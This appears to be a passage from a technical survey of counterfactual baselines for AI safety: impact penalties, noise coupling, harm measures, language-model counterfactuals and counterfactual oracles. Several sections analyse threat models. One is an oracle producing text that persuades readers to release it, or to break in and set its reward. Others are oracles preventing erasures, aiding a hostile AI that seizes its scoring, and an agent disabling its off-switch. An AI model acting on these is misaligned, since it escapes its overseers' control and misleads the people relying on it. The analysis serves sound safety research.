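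*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to agents built on large language models. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. Overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, then score every proposal and a baseline action a_0. The penalty for a proposed action is the sum, over all overseers, of the gap between the overseer's scores for that action and for a_0. The system picks the action with the highest value of U minus λ times the penalty. The baseline action may be to defer, to do nothing or to take the step that does least harm on some known measure.

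This design does not need a simulator, because the overseers score the baseline action directly. Their scores include any assumptions about what would follow from it. The system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, and Overman and Bayati prove that this holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. The proof requires that a cautious enough system stops causing harm. Here, such a system always takes the baseline action, so the baseline action must be harmless. For an agent that edits software, declining to make an edit usually is harmless. But if the baseline action for a car on a bend is to stop steering, each accident would raise λ and make the next accident more likely.

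Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, puts the choice of default into an insurance contract. The contract pairs each risky action with a safer one that serves the same purpose. "Send email" becomes "save draft", and "execute trade" becomes "paper trade", which is a simulated purchase. The agent pays a toll for each action:

toll = ρ(L under do(a), then π⁺) − ρ(L under do(a⁰), then π⁺)

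L is the final loss, ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single risk figure, a⁰ is the safe default, and π⁺ is the policy the agent follows afterwards. The operator can't change the default after seeing the toll, because it would then pick the default with the smallest toll.

The formula uses interventions explicitly, and fixing π⁺ resolves the complaint about the agent that jumps but can't land. Chen says that the toll has a definite value only once the parties have fixed the default, the later policy, the measure of risk, the unit over which they add up exposure and the set of environment models. A default can also be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. For example, if the toll on sending a flood warning is too high, the system may fall back on saving it as a draft, and nobody is warned.

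A baseline that is accurate at deployment can become inaccurate later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an advice-giving AI against a person who acts without it. At deployment this baseline is, in principle, observable, because people made the decisions themselves before the AI arrived. But people's unassisted skill declines with disuse. The paper keeps the baseline fixed and leaves this drift to future work.

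When the AI arrived in the flood-pump town, the engineer failed to prevent damage in half of all storms, so the daily probability of damage without the AI was 0.10. Suppose that after some years without practice the engineer fails in three quarters of storms, which raises that probability to 0.15. With the AI running every day, the probability is 0.05. The AI therefore lowers the probability by 0.05 compared with never having been installed, and by 0.10 compared with being switched off tomorrow. An AI rewarded for the reduction would receive twice as much under the second baseline, entirely because the engineer lost skill.

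## Comparing two histories when the world is partly random

Suppose a vase stands on a shaky shelf and breaks overnight with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. The agent should receive no impact penalty for this vase. Defining inaction does not guarantee that, because the vase may break in the actual history and survive in the baseline history, or the reverse.

Let B be 1 if the vase breaks in the actual history and 0 if it survives, and define B′ the same way for the baseline. A natural penalty is the distance between the two states, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. We can learn by intervening that B and B′ each equal 1 with probability 0.5, but not how often they both equal 1, because nobody observes both histories. The penalty therefore needs a noise coupling, an assumption about how chance events in the two histories are related.

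| Noise coupling | Both break | Only the actual one breaks | Only the baseline one breaks | Neither breaks | Average distance | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are consistent with every possible experiment, as were the two models of the switch and the coin. The last column avoids this problem by averaging each history before comparing the two. The order matters when the comparison takes the absolute value or counts only losses, but not when it is plain subtraction, because the average of B − B′ equals the difference between the averages.

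A penalty of 0.5 doesn't affect the agent's choice if every action incurs it, but when the designer draws the noise independently for each history, the penalty can depend on the action. Suppose the vase breaks with probability 0.9 if left alone. If the agent leaves it alone, the two histories differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the agent smashes it, they differ only when the baseline vase survives, with probability 0.1, so smashing the vase lowers the penalty. If the vase instead breaks one night in ten, the agent can lower its penalty by interfering in another way, locking the vase away. Sharing the noise between the histories removes both incentives, because leaving the vase alone then incurs no penalty.

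Averaging over the random outcomes before comparing the histories also removes differences caused by chance alone, but it hides some real effects. Suppose a vase on a faulty shelf has a 50% chance of breaking each night. An agent repairs the shelf, then tosses its own coin each night and smashes the vase if the coin lands heads. The vase still breaks half the time, so the distance between the averages is 0, and a penalty based on that distance is the same as if the agent had done nothing. Yet on a quarter of nights the agent destroys a vase that would have survived.

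### Morgenbesser's coin

People usually share the noise without thinking about it, meaning they keep random outcomes the same in both histories. The standard example is named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on the toss of a fair coin, and the coin lands heads. A friend says, "If you had bet on heads, you would have won." Most people agree, even if the toss was truly random and came after you declined. A theory that redraws random outcomes from the moment you declined gives heads only a one-half chance, so it makes the friend's remark no better than a guess.

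The usual explanation is that your bet does not affect the coin. The equation for the coin is Coin := N, where N is noise, and the bet does not appear in it. A single-case counterfactual keeps N as it was, so the coin still lands heads. In Hájek's case, by contrast, nobody tossed the coin, so there is no result to carry over.

Now suppose your friend tossed the coin and says, "If you had tossed it, it would have landed heads." Few people would agree. Your thumb would have pushed the coin differently, so we can't infer your result from your friend's. But the probability of heads is one half whoever tosses, so an experimenter who compared thousands of tosses would find that the choice of tosser has no effect. We therefore can't tell from statistics whether the two histories should share an event's noise. That depends on whether the agent's act affects the process that produces the result, even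 if it leaves the odds unchanged.

The designer has to choose whether the two histories share noise when writing the equations. Writing the second coin as Coin := N for both tossers shares the noise, while giving each tosser a separate noise term makes the results independent. The flood pump needs both treatments. Last night's storm carries over, like the coin in the bet, because switching the AI off does not affect the weather. A fault that arises only while the pump runs is like the coin that somebody else would have tossed, so it needs a separate noise term.

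Simulations can lose the coupling by accident. A programmer might run the actual and baseline histories from the same random seed, so that both use the same list of random numbers. If the AI sends one extra message and the simulator draws a number for its delivery time, every later event in that history uses a number one place further down the list. If storms occur on a fifth of days, the weather will then differ between the two histories on about 32 per cent of days (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), although the AI has no influence on it. Giving each type of event its own list, with one entry for each day, prevents this.

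### Where each measure does its averaging

The table applies four measures to the original vase, which breaks half the time. For relative reachability, the world has two states, "intact" and "broken", and the agent can break an intact vase but can't repair a broken one. For the other measures, an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0.

| Measure | Shared noise | Independent noise | Opposed noise |
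|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between states | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Attainable utility preservation, one step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γ^N under the best policy, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. This expectation averages over chance events after the comparison, but not over the earlier ones that helped produce the actual and baseline states. If the actual vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact, the agent has lost access to one of the two states, so the measure is 0.5. With independent noise, this mismatch has probability 0.25, so it contributes 0.125 to the expected measure.

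Krakovna and colleagues mostly avoid the issue by working with deterministic worlds. Their method of estimating reachability and their rollout formula both assume that an action always has the same result. They give no stepwise result for the off-switch test because the assumption fails there.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare expected values instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to its task. The auxiliary value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and afterwards did whatever was best for Rᵢ. The penalty adds up the changes in these values compared with a no-op, written ∅:

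penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale, where R is the task reward, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the auxiliary values after a no-op. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary functions need not describe anything people want. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment reduces the agent's ability to pursue many goals, probably including the one the designers should have given it. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly drawn functions were enough to discourage side effects. They penalise increases in the agent's ability as well as decreases, so that it can't avoid shutdown without a penalty.

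Both values in the penalty start from the same actual state, and each averages over everything that chance might do next. A vase that breaks with the same probability after either action therefore adds nothing to the penalty, and the designer needs only interventions. The version of attainable utility that Krakovna and colleagues tested instead compares the values of two states after chance has acted, so for the vase it gives the same figures as the distance between states. Two versions of the attainable utility penalty can therefore need different theories of counterfactuals.

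Like the simplest stepwise baseline, the one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch that the agent can disable during its first two steps. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at once then has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because an agent maximizing that reward could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off is 250. The one-step agent failed this test. Rollouts correct the penalty, and the planning agents in the experiments looked up to nine steps ahead. But in a random world a rollout can end in many different states. The designer must then specify whether to average the values over those states before comparing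 them, and if not, how to couple the noise.

### Harm to a particular person

The coin-tossing vandal shows why someone might want a measure that depends on the coupling. Richens and colleagues start from a common philosophical account on which an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

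h(a, y) = Σ P(Y would have been y* under ā | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y* and U is the person's utility. The benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. A change of coupling therefore raises or lowers harm and benefit by the same amount, and an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to it. To make the agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ is the degree of harm aversion.

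They illustrate this with an assistant that manages an investment for Alice. Her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. One that maximises the expected return minus a multiple of the variance never chooses the trade, because it treats the market's fluctuations as its own doing. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant does choose the trade, which leaves Alice $10 better off in every case.

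The last result depends on sharing the noise between the two histories. If we drew a new market movement for the default history, the trade would often appear to have lost Alice money. The trade's expected harm would rise from zero to about $52, slightly more than the $51 for cancelling her investment. Sharing the noise is clearly right here because the assistant's trade has no effect on the market, which makes this a case like Morgenbesser's coin.

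In a medical example, Richens and colleagues apply their measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit is 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A lower dose can remove 90 per cent of the expected harm while giving up only 2 per cent of the average benefit. These figures assume that a patient's random response carries over from one dose to another in the way the model's equations describe. Trials can't test this assumption, so the data support the figures for average benefit much better than those for harm.

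Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment. The proof assumes a default action and two others whose possible utilities overlap. It keeps the probability of every outcome the same and changes only how the outcomes of different actions are coupled, so that one action is more harmful than another in one environment and less harmful in the other. An objective computed from outcomes ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it must be wrong in one of them. This is a strong argument that harm requires single-case counterfactuals. It also means an agent can't learn from outcomes which environment it is in, so somebody has to supply the causal model.

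A designer without such a model could assume the most harm the trial data allow, which is 20 per cent of patients for each of the two treatments that leave 80 per cent alive. This is safe, but it assigns the same harm to the treatment that kills nobody as to the one that kills a tenth of all patients.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to making harm depend on a comparison with one default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), they count an action as harmful only if the person's utility falls below a default level, which can depend on the context, and the action caused this outcome instead of a better one. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs and Eve would have stolen them a moment later, a simple comparison shows no harm, because Bob would have lost them anyway. The paper's definition of cause lets us hold some facts fixed, including the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, and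 Alice's theft then counts as harm. Richens and colleagues can get the same result by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, but their definition leaves the user to decide when to do this.

Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. In one of their cases, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. The rival definition lets us hold fixed the fact that this other sharpshooter did not fire. The rescue would then have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues add that the definition is too hard to compute for most machine learning, because it requires a search through possible actions and facts to hold fixed. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts that this search can take a lot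 of computation but predicts that models of harm will have few variables with few values. That prediction does not fit a model with a continuous range of doses.

Both definitions need a coupling, however this dispute is resolved, because both compare what happened with what would have happened under the same noise values. Both also take as given the model that specifies what would have happened.

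### Chaos and coarse-graining

Using the same noise in both histories works only while the agent's influence stays contained. Weather amplifies tiny disturbances, so switching on a computer may eventually change which days have storms. Even if the noise is identical at the start, the weather in the two histories will in time be no more alike than two independent draws. A penalty based on the distance between states would then count every storm that came on a different day against the AI.

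Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast made a large difference, but they think it should still count as low impact because many other small events could have swung the election. They therefore ask which changes someone could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was on.

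Comparing the probabilities of complete worlds would not work, because every complete world either contains a running AI or does not. The two histories would have no worlds in common, and the difference would always be as large as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world w by a list V_w of the values of chosen variables, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. This is coarse-graining. With X for the event that the start signal gets through, the penalty is

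R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists of values. The formula compares probabilities, so it needs no noise coupling. If nobody can tell which breakfast favours which candidate, Alice's chance of winning is the same with and without the AI, and the breakfast adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI can predict the effect and chooses apricots to elect her, her chance rises and the penalty can register it. The result depends on the forecaster as well as the breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as helpful, because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones.

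The choice of variables determines which effects can count. If the list leaves out the election, the AI can rig it without penalty, as long as no listed variable changes as a result. If the list includes the AI's own electricity use, every active AI has a large impact. A whole country's electricity use is acceptable because normal variation hides the AI's share. Continuous quantities such as air pressure also need ranges, and someone has to choose how wide they are. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that if the list includes millions or billions of varied facts, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

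But a longer list can make the formula less sensitive to any one fact. Suppose the list has ten independent yes-or-no facts, each with probability 0.5, so that each of the 1,024 possible combinations has a probability of about 0.001. If the AI makes sure that Alice wins, half of the combinations become twice as likely and the others become impossible. Each combination's probability changes by about 0.001, so R is about 0.001, although Alice's chance of winning has risen by 0.5. With thirty facts, R would be about one in a billion. R is large when the AI forces most of the listed facts at once, and close to zero when it controls one important fact.

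One repair is to add up the sizes of the changes in probability over all combinations and divide by two. This gives 0.5 for the rigged election however many other facts are on the list. The result is also the smallest probability of a mismatch between the two histories that any noise coupling allows, so a designer who uses it is assuming the coupling most favorable to the AI. That assumption is right for the original vase, where the agent has no effect and the smallest possible mismatch is zero. But the result is also zero for the vandal who tosses a coin to decide whether to break the vase.

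### Fixing the noise in a language model

A designer who wants single-case baselines for an agent built on a language model has to decide what counts as the noise. Such a model scores every token, which is a word or part of a word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier proposals, by Ravfogel and colleagues and by Chatzi and colleagues, that write this draw as a structural equation. The program adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Using this distribution ensures that each token is picked with the probability the model gave it. To find out what the model would have written with a different prompt, one infers which random numbers could have produced the actual token,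 then reuses them with the new scores.

This equation does not follow from the model's probabilities. Suppose an agent that controls a floodgate chooses "open" with probability 0.5, "hold" with 0.3 and "close" with 0.2. It chose "hold". With a different weather report, the probabilities would have been 0.3 for "open", 0.3 for "hold" and 0.4 for "close". How likely is it that the agent would still have chosen "hold"?

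| Method of drawing the token | Probability of "hold" again |
|---|---|
| Gumbel numbers, reused | 0.83 |
| One random number between 0 and 1, reused, options in the order open, hold, close | 0.33 |
| The same, options in the order hold, open, close | 1.00 |
| A fresh draw | 0.30 |

The methods that use one random number divide the range from 0 to 1 into a section for each option and pick the option whose section contains the number. A programmer who reorders the list of options could therefore change a penalty that depends on the counterfactual choice, even though all four methods produce the same behaviour in any test of the model.

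Pona and colleagues criticise token-level methods for a different reason. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We then ask what it would have done had it met a lion in a jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent's caution in the actual game makes a reckless choice more likely in the hypothetical one. If the new situation has more options, the noise for the extra options is undefined, and Pona and colleagues had to fill it in with zeros to make a comparison.

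Their alternative adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. The method infers the noise in this variable from the meaning of the observed action, works out the likely meaning in the new situation, and then chooses among the actions with that meaning. It needs only samples from the language model. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging its answers over all the noise gives the ordinary interventional probabilities, so the method changes the coupling but not the results an experiment would give.

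They tested it on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2-XL, a small older model. They altered the model's internal representations to make it write as if about women instead of men, and asked what each biography would have said. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40 per cent of cases with the token-level method and 4 per cent with theirs. In a second test, they changed the last token of a prompt and tracked the emotion in the text that followed. For GPT-2-XL, the emotion changed in 32 per cent of cases with the token-level method and 2 per cent with theirs. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37 and 5 per cent. The gap was smaller when another language model, rather than labelled data, supplied the categories.

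These results show that the method preserves the feature it is designed to preserve. They can't show that the person in the biography really would have had the same profession, because nothing independent of the coupling determines the right answer. As with coarse-graining, the baseline depends largely on the designer's choice of variables. Sorting an agent's actions by a trait such as caution or honesty will preserve that trait in the baseline.

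### Learned models of physical systems

Choosing a coupling is easier in physical systems, because the way forces act can justify one. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies models that learn from recorded experience to predict what follows an action. Its main example is a boat that steers while a hidden current pushes it. The paper proves that no amount of such experience determines where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current. A generative model that infers its own internal noise and reuses it has the same problem, because relabeling the noise separately for each action changes none of its predictions.

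The proposed solution is to keep the prediction error from the actual event and add it to the prediction for the other action:

counterfactual outcome = actual outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres east on its actual heading and 4 metres east on another. If it travelled 13 metres instead of 10, the current added 3, so it would have travelled 7 on the other heading. This estimate is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add together. When they act as separate forces, it is nearly exact over short periods, because each takes time to change the effect of the other.

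The paper tests the rule on images from physical simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. This gives the true counterfactual to check against, which is never available outside a simulator. In four simulated systems, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, the ordinary models explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the same models with the correction explained 86 to 96 per cent. In another test, a planner had to find the action that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 14 to 23 per cent for a planner that had a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the outcome.

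The rule fails when the disturbance changes the effect of the action. With a worn motor that delivers only part of each command, the corrected model explained 6 to 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 41 to 42 per cent for the uncorrected one. The rule also fails when objects may or may not touch. When a robot pushed a block, the correction worsened predictions of the block's speed, even with perfect knowledge of the averages. *Counterfactual World Models* notes that ordinary records can reveal some of these failures but can never confirm that the rule is safe to use. The records must also cover the action in question, so a baseline of doing nothing requires data from times when the system did nothing.

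The rule fails for abrupt events such as a vase breaking. Suppose the agent moved the vase to a shelf where it breaks with probability 0.5, and would otherwise have left it where the probability was 0.2. If the vase broke, the rule gives a baseline of 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. One could read this as a 70 per cent chance that the vase would have broken anyway. But if the vase survived, the rule gives 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which can't be a probability or a state of the vase.

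## Oracles that really hide some of their answers

A designer can avoid guessing what would have happened in a hypothetical situation by occasionally making that situation occur, as the counterfactual oracle's erasure events do.

### The design step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises its reward, and at least one of the texts it could output would lead its readers to release it, which would then get it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would output that text. Switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer would remove its motive to do so, but if this happened every time, nobody could use the answers and the oracle would have no reason to make them good.

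In their design, one round goes as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o.
3. A random device decides whether the erasure event, E, occurs. Its probability is small, say 0.01.
4. If E does not occur, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read o.
5. If E occurs, nobody ever reads o. The automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays a reward of S(F, o).

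The order in step 4 matters because the oracle's round has ended with zero reward by the time a reader could be persuaded of anything.

S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

With g(o) = o² this comes to 2Fo − o², which differs from the familiar −(F − o)² only by F². The oracle can't affect F² when nobody reads its answer, so the same answer scores best under both rules.

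Let I be 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and write E[…] with square brackets for an expected value. The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), so with the squared-error rule its expected reward is

P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E] = −P(E) × (variance of F given E + (E[F | E] − o)²)

When E occurs nobody sees o, so F has the same distribution whatever o is. The oracle therefore cannot change the variance, and it does best by answering o = E[F | E], which makes the last bracket zero. P(E) only multiplies the result, so making erasure rarer does not change the best answer.

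### Why the design needs no ranking of worlds

E[F | E] is an ordinary conditional expectation. Erasure sometimes happens, so an auditor can check the oracle against the recorded outcomes. The device produces worlds without a reader and determines how the answer came to be unread, so nobody has to decide which such world is nearest to ours. The design also needs no noise coupling, because the oracle answers before F has a value and there is no actual outcome to carry over into the hypothetical case. If the device is truly random, conditioning on erasure is equivalent to intervening to cause it, as with the impact penalty's noisy wire.

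The reward is not essential either. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong 2019) replaces it with a program that predicts the next observation in a sequence, always conditional on an erasure having just occurred. Both versions rely on the conditional probability.

Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in machine learning, erasure amounts to choosing training examples at random. The system learns only from the answers that nobody read. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the choice should come after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently on the examples that train it.

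But the device provides data for only one antecedent. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider asking about a world where the oracle does not exist. People in that world would have a reason to build one, so the question would have to suppose that oracles are impossible. No lottery can produce examples of such a world, so a designer who wants that baseline needs a model or a similarity ordering.

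### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1 when forecasts were hidden. When a forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A small neural network had to predict the profit of whichever company it was asked about, and it learned only from erased rounds.

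The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For the company that earns 6 when the forecast is hidden, the trained network forecasts 6. If the public sees that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on public forecasts settles at about 19, however long the network trains.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would give a different answer. Its forecast p has to come true once people have read it, so

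p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5

This self-fulfilling answer is 75 per cent higher than the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen a forecast. This question has only one self-fulfilling answer, but other questions have several.

The experiment confirms that a network trained on erased rounds learns E[F | E]. It provides little evidence about safety, because a network this small, which can only output a number, could not have manipulated anyone.

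An investor who relies on the forecast of 6 will be wrong, since publication raises the profit to 7.8. Heitzig (2026) generalizes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong had already granted much of this in *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. He wrote that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers, because it concerns a world they don't live in.

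This makes the forecast a bad estimate of the published profit, but it does no harm to someone who only wants to rank the companies, because publication multiplies every profit by 1.3 and leaves the order unchanged. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai, for example, proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. Such questions avoid the problem because a sound argument is just as useful to readers in a world where nobody has written it yet.

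When the answer to a question like this is erased, people have to do the work themselves. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against.

### What the derivation assumes

The device must be independent of the question and of everything else that affects F. Suppose the company earns 8 in a boom and 4 in a slump. The two are equally likely, and the oracle can't tell which is coming. The staff hide an answer whenever the scoring computer is idle, which happens in 1.8 per cent of slumps and 0.2 per cent of booms. The overall probability of erasure is still 0.01, but nine in ten erasures now happen in slumps. The oracle will therefore answer 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, although profit would average 6 if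 every forecast were hidden. Idle computers cause the same problem here that cautious operators caused with the flood pump.

The oracle must not be able to influence the device either. Under the squared-error rule, a hidden answer scores zero at best and usually less, while an answer people read scores zero. The oracle would therefore score higher by preventing erasures. Adding a large constant to the score for hidden answers would instead reward the oracle for causing erasures.

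The scoring must also be safe from tampering, especially when erasure is rare. If a good answer earns 1 when scored and the probability of erasure is 0.01, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.01. A manipulative answer that could get a reader to break into the system and set the reward to 1 would have a higher expected reward if it worked on slightly more than 1 per cent of readings. The oracle's reward must therefore already be final when people read its answer, and even a break-in must not be able to change it.

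In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so the oracle's answer is never truly cut off from it. Turner saw making that machine hard to hack as the old problem of keeping a dangerous system in a box. Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the answer sits in a memory buffer until a simple program compares it with the outcome. Paul Christiano added that the usual training method, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, would not itself select for tampering. The risk depends on which goal the network ends up with, because a network whose goal is to make its answer match the outcome might still try to change the outcome. Dai concluded that training would have to produce a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".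 The derivation shows what an agent maximising this reward would do, but not whether training will produce such an agent.

Dai also warns that if the oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will take control of its scoring, it may give answers that help the attacker in return for a high score.

Finally, people must behave after an erasure as they would have if there had been no forecast. But they may know that the system is hiding one. Suppose investors have grown used to the forecasts and get nervous when one is missing, so the company earns 5.4 instead of 6. The oracle will then learn to answer 5.4. That is correct if the clause means "if this forecast had gone missing" but not if it means "if nobody had made a forecast", and erasing forecasts at random doesn't determine which it means.

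Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the hidden answer with the output of a simpler, fixed predictor. Investors then have a forecast to read, but the answer depends on what that forecast is. If the substitute forecast is 5, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2, and if it is 9, the company earns 9.6.

### A second oracle

Suppose another firm's oracle answers the same question, and each system hides its oracle's answer with probability 0.01, independently of the other. When chance hides the first oracle's answer, people still read the second one's 99 times in 100. Suppose they react to it as they would to any single forecast. If both oracles give the same forecast p, then p is correct for the cases in which either one is scored when

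p = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 6

The solution is p = 4.218 / 0.406, or about 10.4. This is almost the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5, and far from the 6 that the design was meant to produce.

This can happen without either oracle manipulating anyone. If the second oracle starts by forecasting 6, profits average 7.78 in the rounds where the first oracle's answer is erased, so the first learns to forecast 7.78. Profits in the second oracle's erased rounds then average 8.84, and once it learns to forecast that, the first's average 9.47. Each step of learning closes about two fifths of the remaining gap. Rubi and Johannes describe the same process with OpenAI and DeepMind each asking an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's answer, so the pair settles only on a forecast that comes true once people have read it.

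Armstrong and O'Rourke saw a version of the problem and ruled that nobody may put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. If people did, the first oracle would answer E[F | E₁], where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer, but people want E[F | E₁ and E₂], where both answers are hidden. For the company that earns 6, the prospect of one repeat question raises the first oracle's answer to 7.78. If people keep asking until an answer gets through, the oracles' forecast rises to exactly 10.5, because someone always reads a forecast eventually.

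The rule is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect users to want an answer to every question, and so to ask again in different words. Related questions also cause trouble, since hiding a profit forecast achieves little if newspapers print the same oracle's dividend forecast. The ban therefore has to be broad. In Armstrong's sample contest entry, about Google's share price in a month's time, the programmers must wait a month after an erasure before asking this oracle or any other.

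One remedy is to reward each oracle only when chance has hidden every oracle's answer. This restores the right condition, but if the draws are independent, all the answers are hidden only once in 10,000 questions with two oracles and once in a million with three. A comment on Dai's post suggests a better remedy, which is to have all the oracles use the same random numbers in the same way. A single draw then hides every answer or none, and all the answers are still hidden once in 100 questions. The table shows the forecast that both oracles learn when the draws are only partly coordinated.

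| Probability that the second answer is hidden, given that the first is | Forecast both oracles learn |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent draws) | 10.4 |
| 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 0.50 | 7.3 |
| 0.90 | 6.2 |
| 1 (one shared draw) | 6.0 |

Coordination therefore has to be nearly complete, but the firms are rivals, and one that secretly reads its oracle's answer while everyone else's is hidden gains a market advantage. Someone also has to decide what counts as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes note that many existing systems and people make forecasts that can be self-fulfilling, and that any line between these and an oracle is somewhat arbitrary. A clause that defines the baseline as "nobody reads the answer" should list the forecasters who share the draw.

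### Questions about long periods

Rare erasure also limits how far ahead an oracle can learn to predict. At an erasure probability of 0.01, an oracle that answers one question a day about the next day gets three or four scored answers a year. An oracle that answers one question a month about the next month waits over eight years on average for a scored answer, and one that answers one question a year about the next year waits a century on average. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one erasure, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. Asking about 26 companies would then give 26 scores, but all from the same year, so a freak recession would distort them all.

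Asking more often doesn't solve the problem, because the forecast periods then overlap. Suppose people ask every day about profits over the next twelve months. Hiding one day's answer changes very little, since they read a nearly identical forecast the day before and will read another the day after. The oracle's answer will again be close to 10.5.

In the comments on *Contest*, one participant worked out a stricter rule: whenever chance hides an answer about the next N days, people stop using oracles for N days, and insurance compensates the clients. The rule would help here, though it was meant for a more exotic danger, that a hostile future AI might pass messages back through a chain of oracles whose periods overlap. Its big drawback is the time the oracles would spend out of use. With one question a day and a 0.01 chance of erasure, they would run for about 100 days between erasures. They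 would therefore be out of use 23 per cent of the time if the answers were about the next 30 days, and 78 per cent of the time if the answers were about the next year.

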